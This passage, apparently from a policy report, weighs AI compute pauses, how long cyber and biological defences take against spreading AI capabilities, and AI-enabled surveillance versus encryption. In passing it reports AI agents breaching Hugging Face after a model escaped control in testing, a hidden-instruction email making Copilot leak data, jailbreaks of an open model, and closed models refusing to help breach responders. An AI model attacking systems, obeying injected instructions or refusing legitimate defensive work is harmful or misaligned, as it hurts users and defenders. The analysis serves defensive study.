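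A government that wanted to restart could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that agreement from only some countries might be enough, but the United States and China would be very unlikely to accept a rule that let other countries outvote them.

A country could also leave early in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke intends this for cases where an outsider obtains enough chips to rival the members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so a longer notice period could leave the members bound by the limit while the outsider overtook them. A member that simply wants to race could use the same clause. But open withdrawal is less dangerous than cheating, because the other members learn of it at once and can prepare to restart.

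Five years is much longer than Gan's model supports with its original inputs. In that model, the agreement fails in month 18.9 because a cheating follower could then catch up in 6.9 months, while the leader still has 17 months to wait. If the pause were due to end within 6.9 months, the follower wouldn't have time to catch up by cheating. A pause of about 26 months should therefore hold to its end, and negotiators could renew it if monitoring had become cheaper by then. A five-year pause would probably need cheaper monitoring or a cap on chips from early on.

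Ending the limit all at once would also be dangerous. If compute doubles every six months, a country that pauses for two years will have 16 times as much when it restarts as when it stopped, and could move through several levels of capability faster than researchers can test the models. Finke would instead raise the limit in steps. Governments could stop after any step if the new models behaved badly, but they would have to keep inspecting data centres until the last step.

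## Whether defenders can use the time before a capability spreads

A long pause or a lag of a few months makes people safer only if they get something done in the meantime. Defence works when the time needed to prepare, *P*, is shorter than the adaptation buffer, *B*:

*P* < *B*

For software, *B* is about four to seven months, if AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking is a fair guide. *P* includes the time needed to find a flaw, confirm it, write a fix and get users to install it. If users are slow to install the fix, *P* is long even when the other steps are quick.

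There is no equally good estimate of *B* for biology. Using four to seven months for both fields makes them easy to compare, but biological skills could spread faster or slower than hacking skills.

### What early access to Mythos achieved

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". According to Fasano and colleagues, it was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their code before attackers had anything similar.

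Finding flaws turned out to be the easy part of the defenders' work. Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of them in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find two versions earlier. Mythos also found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, and built an attack that would let someone run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

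Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos had rated serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as Mythos had estimated. By May 22 Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average, but this is probably an underestimate, since unfinished fixes presumably weren't counted. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

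In November the security company VulnCheck looked at the results and called them "a staggering failure". VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked these numbers against Anthropic's own dashboard and found the comparison unfair. Most of the 37,966 were candidates that Anthropic hadn't yet reported to anyone, and maintainers had actually fixed 629 flaws, of which Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 as "fixed". Neither count includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repaired in their own products. (VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, and Cornelißen runs a small flaw-finding project.)

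Even the fairer count is low. The table compares it with some other efforts, including one by the security firm Trail of Bits.

| Who reported the flaws | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to open-source projects, by May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Anthropic to open-source projects, by November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Trail of Bits to open-source projects, around August | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
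| Cornelißen's project to 15 open-source projects | 120 | about 96 | 80% |
| Mozilla, in its own browser | 271 | 271 | 100% |

Openwall, a security site, recorded the May figures in the first row. The rates aren't strictly comparable because the reports differ in age and seriousness, but fixes seem to come faster when the finder checks each report carefully or owns the code. Anthropic's business customers, using a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day, mainly because they were repairing their own software. Between May and November, open-source maintainers fixed about three of Anthropic's reported flaws a day.

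Anthropic was meanwhile sending maintainers about 21 reports a day. At three fixes a day, the 4,458 reports still open on November 2 would take about four years to clear, even if no more arrived. The real workload is smaller, since some reports describe minor flaws or no flaw at all, but it takes someone hours to find that out. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, checked five findings that Mythos had marked as confirmed and found only one flaw, of low severity. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that human reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates.

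### How long fixes take to reach users

A fix protects nobody until people install it. Anthropic acknowledges that this often takes a long time but gives no figure for Glasswing's fixes. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches gives some idea, using older data on other flaws. It found that once patches were available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. About 8% were still open after a year.

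Attacks can do more harm when defenders are slow to install a fix. Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows on March 14, 2017, and the WannaCry worm began spreading through that flaw 59 days later. The worm disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts, because many of their computers didn't have the patch.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Models that read code well make this quicker, so users have less time to install each update.

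In November Anthropic decided that it could no longer count on flaws staying secret for long. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that when one model can find a flaw, other models increasingly find it too. From January 2027 the company will give maintainers 30 days to fix a serious flaw before publishing it, down from 90, and 45 days for other flaws. It will negotiate longer deadlines where a fix is hard to deploy, as in critical infrastructure. The shorter deadline will therefore help least with some of the systems where an attack would do the most damage.

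### What happened when the head start ended

Mythos Preview's head start over open-weight models lasted a little under five months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and gave vetted security partners two weeks to test it before publishing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark for finding known flaws but trailed them at turning flaws into attacks. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of their simulated tests.

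The security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 less impressive at whole operations. The model completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

No wave of attacks followed immediately. On October 6, over a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Nathan Lambert of Interconnects said nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model, according to Blog Donweb. Of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, it found evidence that attackers had used only 2. This is some reason to think the danger was overstated, but the same pattern would appear if defenders fixed the most useful flaws first, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. A month or two is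 too short to know which explanation is right.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe told ChinaTalk that AI has so far favoured defenders, but he expects governments to retrain open-weight models into powerful cyber weapons. Retraining would take time after the weights are released, so an autumn with few attacks wouldn't rule out such weapons.

### An attack with no buffer at all

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face happened before the capability behind it had spread. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI later identified its own models as the source, including one it hadn't released (SecureWorld, *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*). The Record reports that the agents got into some internal datasets and obtained several service credentials, but that Hugging Face found no sign they had tampered with the public models it hosts.

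Defenders get an adaptation buffer only if the first company to have a capability keeps it under control. Here, the company lost control of its model during testing, so *B* was zero and no other defender could have had the same model first. A longer lag before open-weight models caught up wouldn't have helped.

The closed models that refused to help the responders were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face called the refusals "a gap worth planning for". The responders instead used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Running the model themselves also kept the attacker's data and the leaked credentials inside the company, according to ITPro.

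Arranging access in advance takes little effort, and some defenders can finish it within even the shortest plausible time before a capability spreads. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing and its programme for verified security professionals into three tiers of access. In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, experts told Todd that finding bugs faster helps, but fixing them remains the bottleneck.

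### Why biology may be harder to defend

Biology is Amodei's example of a field where an attack could be quick and defence could take years. Once released, a virus would spread by itself, while defenders would have to notice the outbreak, identify the virus, develop, test and manufacture a vaccine, and give it to billions of people.

Covid shows how long it takes to develop and distribute a defence when the work goes unusually well. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. The first volunteer received a dose in March. Britain authorised a vaccine in early December, almost 11 months after the sequence came out. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

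A software maker can repair a flaw before anyone attacks it, but a vaccine maker can't test a vaccine against a virus that doesn't exist yet. So early access to a capable model is less useful to biological defenders, unless they spend the time on protections that work against many diseases.

The strongest evidence against Amodei is that biological attacks have often failed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists. It tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s, but isn't known to have killed anyone with either. It later killed 13 people in the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon. Biological work depends heavily on practical skill, and the need for similar tacit knowledge slowed some early nuclear programmes.

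In mid-2025 the research organisation Active Site also tested whether AI supplies that skill. In its randomised trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling the steps of making a virus. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core sequence, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. Pooling the individual tasks, Active Site estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

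That interval includes both a small drop in success and a doubling of it, so the trial doesn't refute Amodei. It also tested novices using models that are now more than a year old. A trained biologist with a current model might do much better, and could be a more likely attacker. The trial does show that a model's good answers to biology questions don't automatically lead to success in the lab.

### Screening, detection and protective equipment

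An attacker who can't easily obtain a virus may try to order its genetic material from a company that makes synthetic DNA. Many suppliers compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. But in a test run with the FBI's approval, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI-redesigned versions of toxins could evade screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

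American rules on screening synthetic DNA orders have relied on conditions attached to research funding. A 2024 framework required federally funded institutions to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise it, and they missed the deadline. A determined buyer needs only one careless supplier, so a rule that covers most of the market gives much less protection than one that covers all of it.

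Earlier detection would leave fewer people to treat. If infections double every four days (a made-up rate), an outbreak found four weeks sooner is 1/128 the size. Many places now test wastewater for known diseases. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could also reveal an unfamiliar virus, but fewer places do this. Health services still have to act on the warning.

Masks and air filters can work even when the virus hasn't been identified. In March 2020 the American national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, while the health department estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. The stockpile had grown to over 750 million by January 2022, when the White House decided to give away 400 million. Reusable respirators would reduce the number needed, because one worker can wear the same one for months.

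### Preparation times against the buffer

The table gives rough times for these jobs. The rows on installing a software fix combine Anthropic's two-week average with Verizon's 55 days, and assume that the number of unprotected systems halves every further 55 days. The respirator row assumes production of about 95 million respirators a month, roughly what 3M's American factories were making at the end of 2020.

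| Job | Time needed | Can it start before an attack? | Does it fit in 4–7 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a fix for one serious flaw | 2 weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Fix it and protect half the affected systems | 2.3 months | Yes | Yes |
| Fix it and protect nine-tenths of them | 6.5 months | Yes | Only near the upper end |
| Clear Anthropic's open reports at the recent pace | Almost 4 years | Yes | No |
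| Revise the American DNA-screening rules | 3 months planned, deadline missed | Yes | On paper |
| Make 3.5 billion respirators | About 3 years | Yes | No |
| Get a new vaccine authorised, as for Covid | Almost 11 months | Mostly no | No |

Defenders can fix a single software flaw before a capability spreads if the software's owner is responsive. They don't have time to fix all known flaws, or to protect equipment that nobody updates. In biology, a new vaccine would come too late almost everywhere. Governments have a better chance if they use the time for DNA screening and for protecting the most exposed workers, which takes far fewer respirators than protecting everyone.

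The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations wants to cut vaccine development to 100 days. This would be a large improvement, but the 100 days begin only after someone identifies the virus, and they don't include manufacturing and distribution. If infections doubled every four days and nothing slowed them, 100 days would allow 25 doublings, turning one case into more than 30 million. Masks, filters and early detection would have to hold the outbreak back until the vaccine arrived.

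### What more delay would buy

Extra time helps a lot at first when a flaw has a known fix. On the table's assumptions, about 26% of affected systems would still be open to attack after four months and about 8% after seven. Verizon's figures still show 8% open after a year, so the table's assumptions are too optimistic in putting the share below 3% after ten months. The last systems are often ones that nobody maintains or that their owners can't switch off, and more time won't protect those unless someone pays to replace them.

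Delay alone does not reduce the open-source backlog. When maintainers receive 21 reports a day and fix 3, three more months leave them with over 1,600 additional open reports. They need more people, better checking of reports before they are sent, or ready-made fixes they can trust. Anthropic already offers maintainers free scanning and tools, and says it includes a fix or other mitigation where possible. If that help let maintainers fix 25 reports a day, the backlog would start to shrink over the same three months.

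In biology, three extra months of production would add about 285 million respirators, or 8% of the 3.5 billion. The same time might be enough to pass a screening law or install air filters in some hospitals. If governments do none of this, a three-month delay only postpones the attack by three months. The missed American deadline is a small example of unused time, since it left suppliers with no new rule to follow.

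Some defences do improve without special effort, as people replace old phones and computers and scientists keep working on vaccines. But attackers also learn during a delay, so this progress is a weak reason to expect waiting to help.

### How ready societies are

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* describes measures to build resilience as uneven and largely untested. Glasswing fits this description. By the summer it had reached about 200 organisations, many of them large, but it excluded nearly all the businesses and public services that run those organisations' software. A small water company could benefit from the partners' fixes, but still needed someone to install them.

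Measures of readiness can also mislead. The 2019 Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on epidemic readiness and ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both then had higher Covid death rates than many countries ranked below them. The index counted things like laboratories and official plans, but it couldn't measure whether leaders would act on a warning or whether the public would cooperate.

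Drills would give better evidence. A hospital could measure how many days it takes to install an urgent fix on every machine, and a health department could ship respirators to a city without notice and time their arrival. If the fix takes 200 days and the capability may spread in only 120, the hospital must start work on the basis of a forecast, before the new model appears.

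## What strong encryption would have to accomplish

A hospital needs months to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, but anyone with an encrypted messaging app already has some defence against AI-assisted surveillance. How well it protects them depends on the app, the phone, the law and the other people in the conversation.

Collecting messages has been cheap for decades. The Nation's *The Key to Ending Mass Surveillance?*, an essay written in the years after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American spying, notes that a three-minute call between New York and London cost about $40 in the 1970s, adjusted for inflation, and well under a penny by 2005. The cost of intercepting calls also fell quickly. Understanding intercepted messages stayed expensive because somebody had to listen to or read them, but machine learning removes most of that labour.

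### What it costs to read everyone's messages

Suppose a country has 50 million people who each send 40 messages a day, and an average message is 20 tokens long. Together they produce

50,000,000 × 40 × 20 = 40 billion tokens a day.

If a model costs 10 cents per million tokens, using it to read every message costs $4,000 a day. Human readers who spent five seconds on each message would need about 347,000 eight-hour shifts a day. At $100 a shift, they would cost $35 million a day, almost 9,000 times as much.

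The price of ten cents is illustrative, but real prices are similar. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 nano, a small model, at 5 cents per million tokens read and 40 cents per million written. At those rates, reading the country's messages would cost $2,000 a day, and writing a one-token label for each would add $800. Instructions to the model would add a little more. The price of a given level of performance has been falling quickly, so the same job should cost less by December 2026. A government could also run an open-weight model on its own servers, so that no company could refuse the work.

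The model would make mistakes, and if it wrongly flagged one message in 1,000, it would raise two million false alarms a day. People could glance at all of these in about 350 shifts, but investigating each for ten minutes would take over 40,000 shifts. The labour required therefore still limits a government that wants to be fair, but it limits a government much less if it is willing to act on suspicion or mainly wants people to be afraid.

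The essay *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* applies similar reasoning to police work. Searching the phone records of everyone in Los Angeles after each murder would waste many hours of investigators' time, which is one reason such searches seem unreasonable. If a model can review records for pennies, the police might want to look at a hundred times as many.

### How encryption changes the cost

Most internet services encrypt messages on the way to the company's servers, but the company can read them there, so police can ask the company for them. Whittaker describes a Nebraska case in which Meta handed over unencrypted Facebook Messenger conversations that helped convict a mother and daughter over an abortion.

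With end-to-end encryption, each phone creates a pair of mathematically related keys. It keeps the private key and gives the public one to the messaging service, which passes it to the user's contacts. When two people message each other, each phone combines its own private key with the other's public key. Both phones get the same secret, which they use to scramble and unscramble messages. Seizing the service's servers therefore doesn't reveal what anyone wrote.

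A watcher must instead break into the phones. The Nation argues that this is feasible only against small numbers of targets, since each attack costs money and risks discovery. The table compares the yearly costs of the two methods, excluding fixed costs. It uses the $4,000-a-day figure for reading, or about 3 cents per person per year, and an invented cost of $1,000 per phone.

| People watched | Reading unencrypted messages | Breaking into phones |
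|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3 | $100,000 |
| 10,000 | About $300 | $10 million |
| 50 million | About $1.5 million | $50 billion |

Attacking more targets also makes discovery more likely. If each attack has a one-in-1,000 chance of exposing the flaw it uses, the chance that someone notices is about 10% after 100 attacks and over 99.9% after 10,000. Once someone notices, the phone's maker can fix the flaw for everybody.

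Known spyware campaigns fit this pattern. In 2019 WhatsApp accused the Israeli company NSO Group of sending spyware to about 1,400 devices, when the app had around 1.5 billion users. That was terrible for the journalists and activists among the targets, but it wasn't mass surveillance.

The protection depends on attacks staying expensive, and a model that finds software flaws could make them cheaper. If the cost fell from $1,000 to $1 per phone, breaking into 50 million phones would cost $50 million, which many governments could afford. Watchers also don't need to break into every phone, because each one contains other people's messages. If they control a random 1% of phones, they can read about 2% of two-person conversations and 18% of 20-person conversations.

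Encryption keeps mass surveillance expensive only if several other things are true:

| What has to be true | What a watcher can do otherwise |
|---|---|
| Encryption is on by default and covers backups | Ask the company for a readable copy |
| The company can't obtain or replace users' keys | Order the company to add a key |
| Phones are hard to break into | Read messages on the phones, in bulk |
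| The network hides who talks to whom | Map people's relationships without reading a word |
| Ciphers resist future computers | Store messages now and decrypt them later |
| The law permits all this | Ban the app, or make it inspect messages first |

### Backups, keys and phones

WhatsApp, Signal and Apple's iMessage encrypt conversations end to end by default, and Meta began to do the same for Messenger in December 2023. Telegram does so only in its optional "secret chats", and most email is not encrypted this way.

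Backups are a common gap in end-to-end encryption. WhatsApp has offered end-to-end encrypted backups since 2021, and Apple has offered them for iCloud since 2022, but users have to turn them on. A backup contains both sides of a conversation, so people who protect their own backups still depend on everyone they write to doing the same. If everyone makes a backup and 30% of people protect theirs, both copies of a two-person conversation are safe only 9% of the time.

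Because the messaging company distributes the public keys, it could secretly substitute its own and read what people send. Users can rule this out by comparing a code on their two phones, but few do. In 2023 WhatsApp and Apple introduced automatic checks against a log of keys. A secret substitution is still possible, but these checks make it much easier to detect.

Phones have become harder to attack. Apple has offered a restrictive Lockdown Mode since 2022 for people who expect to be targets, and in 2025 it added hardware protection against a common class of memory errors. But many people use older or cheaper phones that no longer get updates.

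AI assistants can also expose encrypted messages. An assistant that summarises a group chat needs the decrypted text. If it runs on the phone, the text can stay there, but if it runs on a company's ordinary servers, a readable copy leaves the encrypted channel and a court can order the company to hand it over. If even one member uses an assistant that runs this way, the whole group's messages are exposed. Microsoft's Recall feature, which regularly saves screenshots on Windows computers, raised the same concern. In May 2025 Signal responded by blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default.

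Attackers can also use an assistant against its user. In June 2025, security researchers described how a single email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed that flaw, but a similar attack on a widely used assistant could bring back some of the economies of scale that encryption is supposed to remove.

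### Who talks to whom

Encryption hides what a message says but not necessarily who sent it, when, or to whom. In an example from The Nation, two colleagues who have never texted each other suddenly exchange many messages. Calls to an abortion clinic follow, and six weeks later one colleague sends the other money. An observer could infer much of what happened without reading the messages.

Software has analysed such metadata for years, but a language model could write a plausible story about every person in the records. Some of the stories would be wrong, and the people they describe might never find out.

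Signal is designed to keep very little metadata, and it can deliver many messages without revealing the sender to its servers. Tor, a network of volunteer-run computers, protects web browsing by passing traffic through several relays. Only the first relay can see where the user is connecting from, and only the last can see which site they are visiting. Someone who can watch both ends of the connection may still match them by the timing and volume of the traffic. Adding delays and dummy traffic makes this harder but makes the connection slower and more expensive. Most people use neither Signal nor Tor, so concealing metadata is probably the condition current technology is furthest from meeting.

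### Messages that someone decrypts later

An eavesdropper can store encrypted messages and wait for a way to read them. The main worry is a large quantum computer, which could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the methods most systems have used to agree on keys. Nobody has built one powerful enough, but the sender can't recall a message that someone has already copied, just as Moonshot can't recall Kimi K3.

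The cryptographer Michele Mosca expresses the problem as

*x* + *y* > *z*,

where *x* is how many years the messages must stay secret, *y* is how many years it takes to change the encryption, and *z* is how many years remain until a suitable quantum computer exists. If medical messages must stay secret for 20 years and the change takes five, a quantum computer within 25 years would expose some of them.

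The move to post-quantum encryption is well under way for messages in transit. Signal began using post-quantum key agreement in 2023, and iMessage followed in 2024. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. In October 2025 the internet company Cloudflare reported that over half of the human web traffic it handled used post-quantum encryption. Digital signatures, which prove who sent or approved something, are changing more slowly. Replacing them is less urgent because an attacker can't use a future computer to forge a signature today.

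### What AI has done to ciphers and to the software around them

An attacker can break encryption through a mathematical flaw in the cipher or, even if the cipher is perfect, through an error in the code that implements it. A mathematical flaw affects every program that uses the cipher, while a coding error affects only the programs that contain it.

The wolfSSL flaw described earlier is one of the coding errors that AI has already found in widely used products. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use for encryption.

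The mathematical results are impressive but less immediately dangerous. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos had found a much better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Mythos found the attack in about 60 hours, using $100,000 of computing and occasional guidance from an Anthropic researcher who was not a specialist in this area. The attack cut the work needed to break a small version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK.

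Mythos also improved an attack on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that protects much of the world's data. AES-128 scrambles data in 10 rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer. The new attack works on a 7-round version and is 200–800 times faster than the previous best, but it requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ pieces of text the attacker chooses. At a trillion a second, this would take about 1.3 trillion years.

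A third result made it practical to attack 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The best previous attack needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of texts, which made it impossible in practice, while the new one needs fewer than 2³⁰ texts and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full 24-round cipher remains unbroken.

*Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) relays similar findings from a new benchmark, CryptanalysisBench. Models found a previously unknown way to recover keys from one published encryption scheme and a mistake in the security proof of another. Schneier calls the results early but worth watching.

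The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains why public-key cryptography, which phones use to agree on keys and check identities, is more exposed than ciphers like AES, in which both sides share a key. Shared-key ciphers are deliberately messy, which leaves little structure for a model to exploit. Public-key cryptography has to rest on tidy mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and hard in the other. Only a few such problems are known, and too few people have studied them for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist. The HAWK attack needed no new mathematics, only a more thorough use of existing tools.

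According to the post, this is a very good time for AI to learn cryptanalysis, because engineers are already replacing public-key systems and can still reject a weak candidate. That seems right for schemes nobody uses yet. But the mathematical problems behind post-quantum cryptography have had less scrutiny than the old ones, and a serious flaw in a standard that companies have just adopted would be very awkward. Using an old and a new method together, as Signal and many websites do, reduces this risk because an attacker has to break both.

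Checking claimed attacks is becoming a bottleneck, much as it has for software flaws. Mythos found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in it. An attack that can be run, like the one on the small version of HAWK, is much easier to check.

AI can also make people more confident in existing encryption. In 2000 the United States adopted a signature standard with elliptic curves derived from unexplained "seed" numbers, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied. Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the seeds' origin, notes that these curves secure much of the web. Some people feared that the agency had tried many seeds until it got a curve with a secret weakness. They had some reason for suspicion since, as Whittaker recounts, the NSA allegedly paid the security company RSA $10 million to put a vulnerability in its software.

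The best available explanation for the ECDSA curves' seeds had been that an NSA employee made them from a joke about giving two colleagues a raise. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) reports that an ordinary random number generator, started with timestamps from a computer's clock, produced them. An internal Claude model worked this out in under half an hour. The finding makes a deliberate back door much less plausible. It isn't an attack on the curves, and nobody has to change anything.

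For now, flaws in the software around encryption are a more pressing danger to ordinary users than a broken public-key standard. A broken standard is less likely but would be much worse, because replacing it would take years, as the move to post-quantum cryptography shows.

### Scanning messages before encryption

The Nation advises people to trust mathematics rather than law, because the law has a poor record of restraining spies. But a government can outlaw strong encryption, or keep it legal and require apps to inspect messages before encrypting them.

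The second approach is client-side scanning, in which the app checks content on the phone before encrypting it or after decrypting it. To find known images of child sexual abuse, the app compares each picture's digital fingerprint with those on a list. To find new images, or adults trying to groom children, it needs a machine-learning classifier that estimates how suspicious the content is.

These tasks have very different error rates. Suppose people in the example country send 200 million pictures a day. If fingerprint matching is wrong once in a million times, it produces 200 false matches a day. If a classifier is wrong once in 1,000 times, it produces 200,000. (Both rates are invented.)

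Supporters of scanning point to real victims, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection organisation, says that matching known images is effective and respects privacy. Opponents worry about what else the system could look for. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) cites a 2021 paper in which cryptographers described such scanning as bulk interception spread across every device. Scanning would also remove the effort that encryption adds to surveillance, because once every phone has a scanner, a government can search for something new by changing the list of material to match, without attacking any phones.

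The European Union has argued about this since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law that critics call "chat control", which originally included scanning encrypted messages. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that both the European Parliament and the member states came to reject that part. According to Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, leaked papers from the spring show a provisional agreement to leave encrypted content out of the law, which would probably rule out client-side scanning.

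A separate temporary law let companies scan unencrypted messages. It lapsed on April 3, 2026, after Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026). Meister reports that some large technology companies kept scanning anyway. In July the EU passed a replacement, which will last until April 3, 2028, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. It excludes communications "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied" (European Parliament and Council, *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC*, 2026).

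By November the main dispute was about unencrypted messages. At least nine countries wanted to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wanted searches only for known material, aimed at particular suspects and approved by a judge. Negotiators hoped to settle this on December 8, but *EU’s Chat Control 2.0 talks over mass message scanning collapse* (Lekander, 2026) reports that the talks ended without agreement. Encrypted messages therefore stay outside the temporary rules, but their exclusion from the permanent law isn't final.

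Other governments have gone further. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups, and Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup protection from British users. In August American officials said Britain had dropped the demand, but newspapers reported in October that it had issued a new one covering only British users. India can require large messaging services to identify who first sent a message, and China's counter-terrorism law requires companies to help with decryption.

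Encryption software is as hard to recall as model weights, as the American export controls of the 1990s showed. A ban would therefore do little to stop a determined criminal, who could keep using an existing program. But it could take encryption away from ordinary people, who get it by default from a few companies that governments can fine or whose apps they can have removed from app stores, and mass surveillance would become easy again.

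### What encryption can't hide

As Whittaker's account of the 1990s suggests, strong encryption doesn't stop companies from collecting data about their users, and much of the information wanted by anyone conducting surveillance was never in private messages.

Encryption doesn't stop a government from installing cameras that record people's faces in the street, though the law can limit face recognition. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, describes Sharp Eyes, a Chinese programme that links more than 200 million AI-enabled cameras. In Xinjiang, the authorities have combined camera footage with data from Wi-Fi networks and police checkpoints to flag people as risky.

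Governments can also buy data. Many phone apps collect their users' locations, and brokers sell the records. An American intelligence report declassified in 2023 acknowledged that agencies buy large amounts of such information, some of which would otherwise be hard to get. Removing names from the records gives only limited protection. One study found that four places and times are enough to single out 95% of people in a set of mobile-phone records.

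Public writing is harder still to protect, because its author wants people to read it. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could identify the people behind anonymous accounts. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave an agent a summary of what each person had written. The agent searched the web, compared possible matches and either gave a name or declined to guess.

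The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. In a second test, the agent identified 9 of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had published after removing some personal details, though Lermen and colleagues couldn't fully verify those matches.

The researchers also built a system that could search large collections of profiles. One model extracts facts and habits from each person's posts, a search finds similar profiles, and another model examines the best candidates and outputs a confidence level. When 99% of the system's answers had to be right, it matched 45.1% of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, compared with 0.1% for an older method. On a harder task, linking accounts across film discussions on Reddit, it found only 2.8% of the matches at the same accuracy.

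The first set of users was probably easier to identify than most, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. People who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't trying hard to stay anonymous, and they may reveal more in their posts. So the 67% shouldn't be taken as the share of all anonymous users whom AI can identify. The price may matter more, because at $1 to $4 per account, trying to identify a million accounts would cost $1–4 million. If the error rate from the first test carried over, the agent would also name the wrong person for about 74,000 accounts.

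The agents relied on facts as well as style, but style alone can be enough to identify someone. A comment under *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* mentions that the journalist Kelsey Piper found that Claude Opus 4.7 could reliably name her as the author of unpublished text. Piper has published a great deal, so this is weak evidence that the model could identify people who have written only a few hundred forum posts.

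AI can also disguise a writer's style. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, had language models identify a writer's habits from a few samples and then rewrite the text without them. On blogs and reviews, this cut by 60–70% the score of programs that guess authorship, while keeping the meaning. But a paraphrase that keeps the meaning also keeps identifying details, such as that the writer is a vet in a small town and owns three greyhounds. Using a hosted model also reveals the original text to whoever runs the model, so a model on the writer's own computer is safer.

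### Computing on private data

Encryption protects data while it is stored or sent, but an AI service normally has to decrypt the data to use it. Several techniques are designed to avoid this, but each has a drawback.

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with data it can't read. It works well for some small tasks, but for large models it can be thousands of times slower than ordinary computing. At a thousandfold slowdown, an answer that costs 1 cent would cost about $10.

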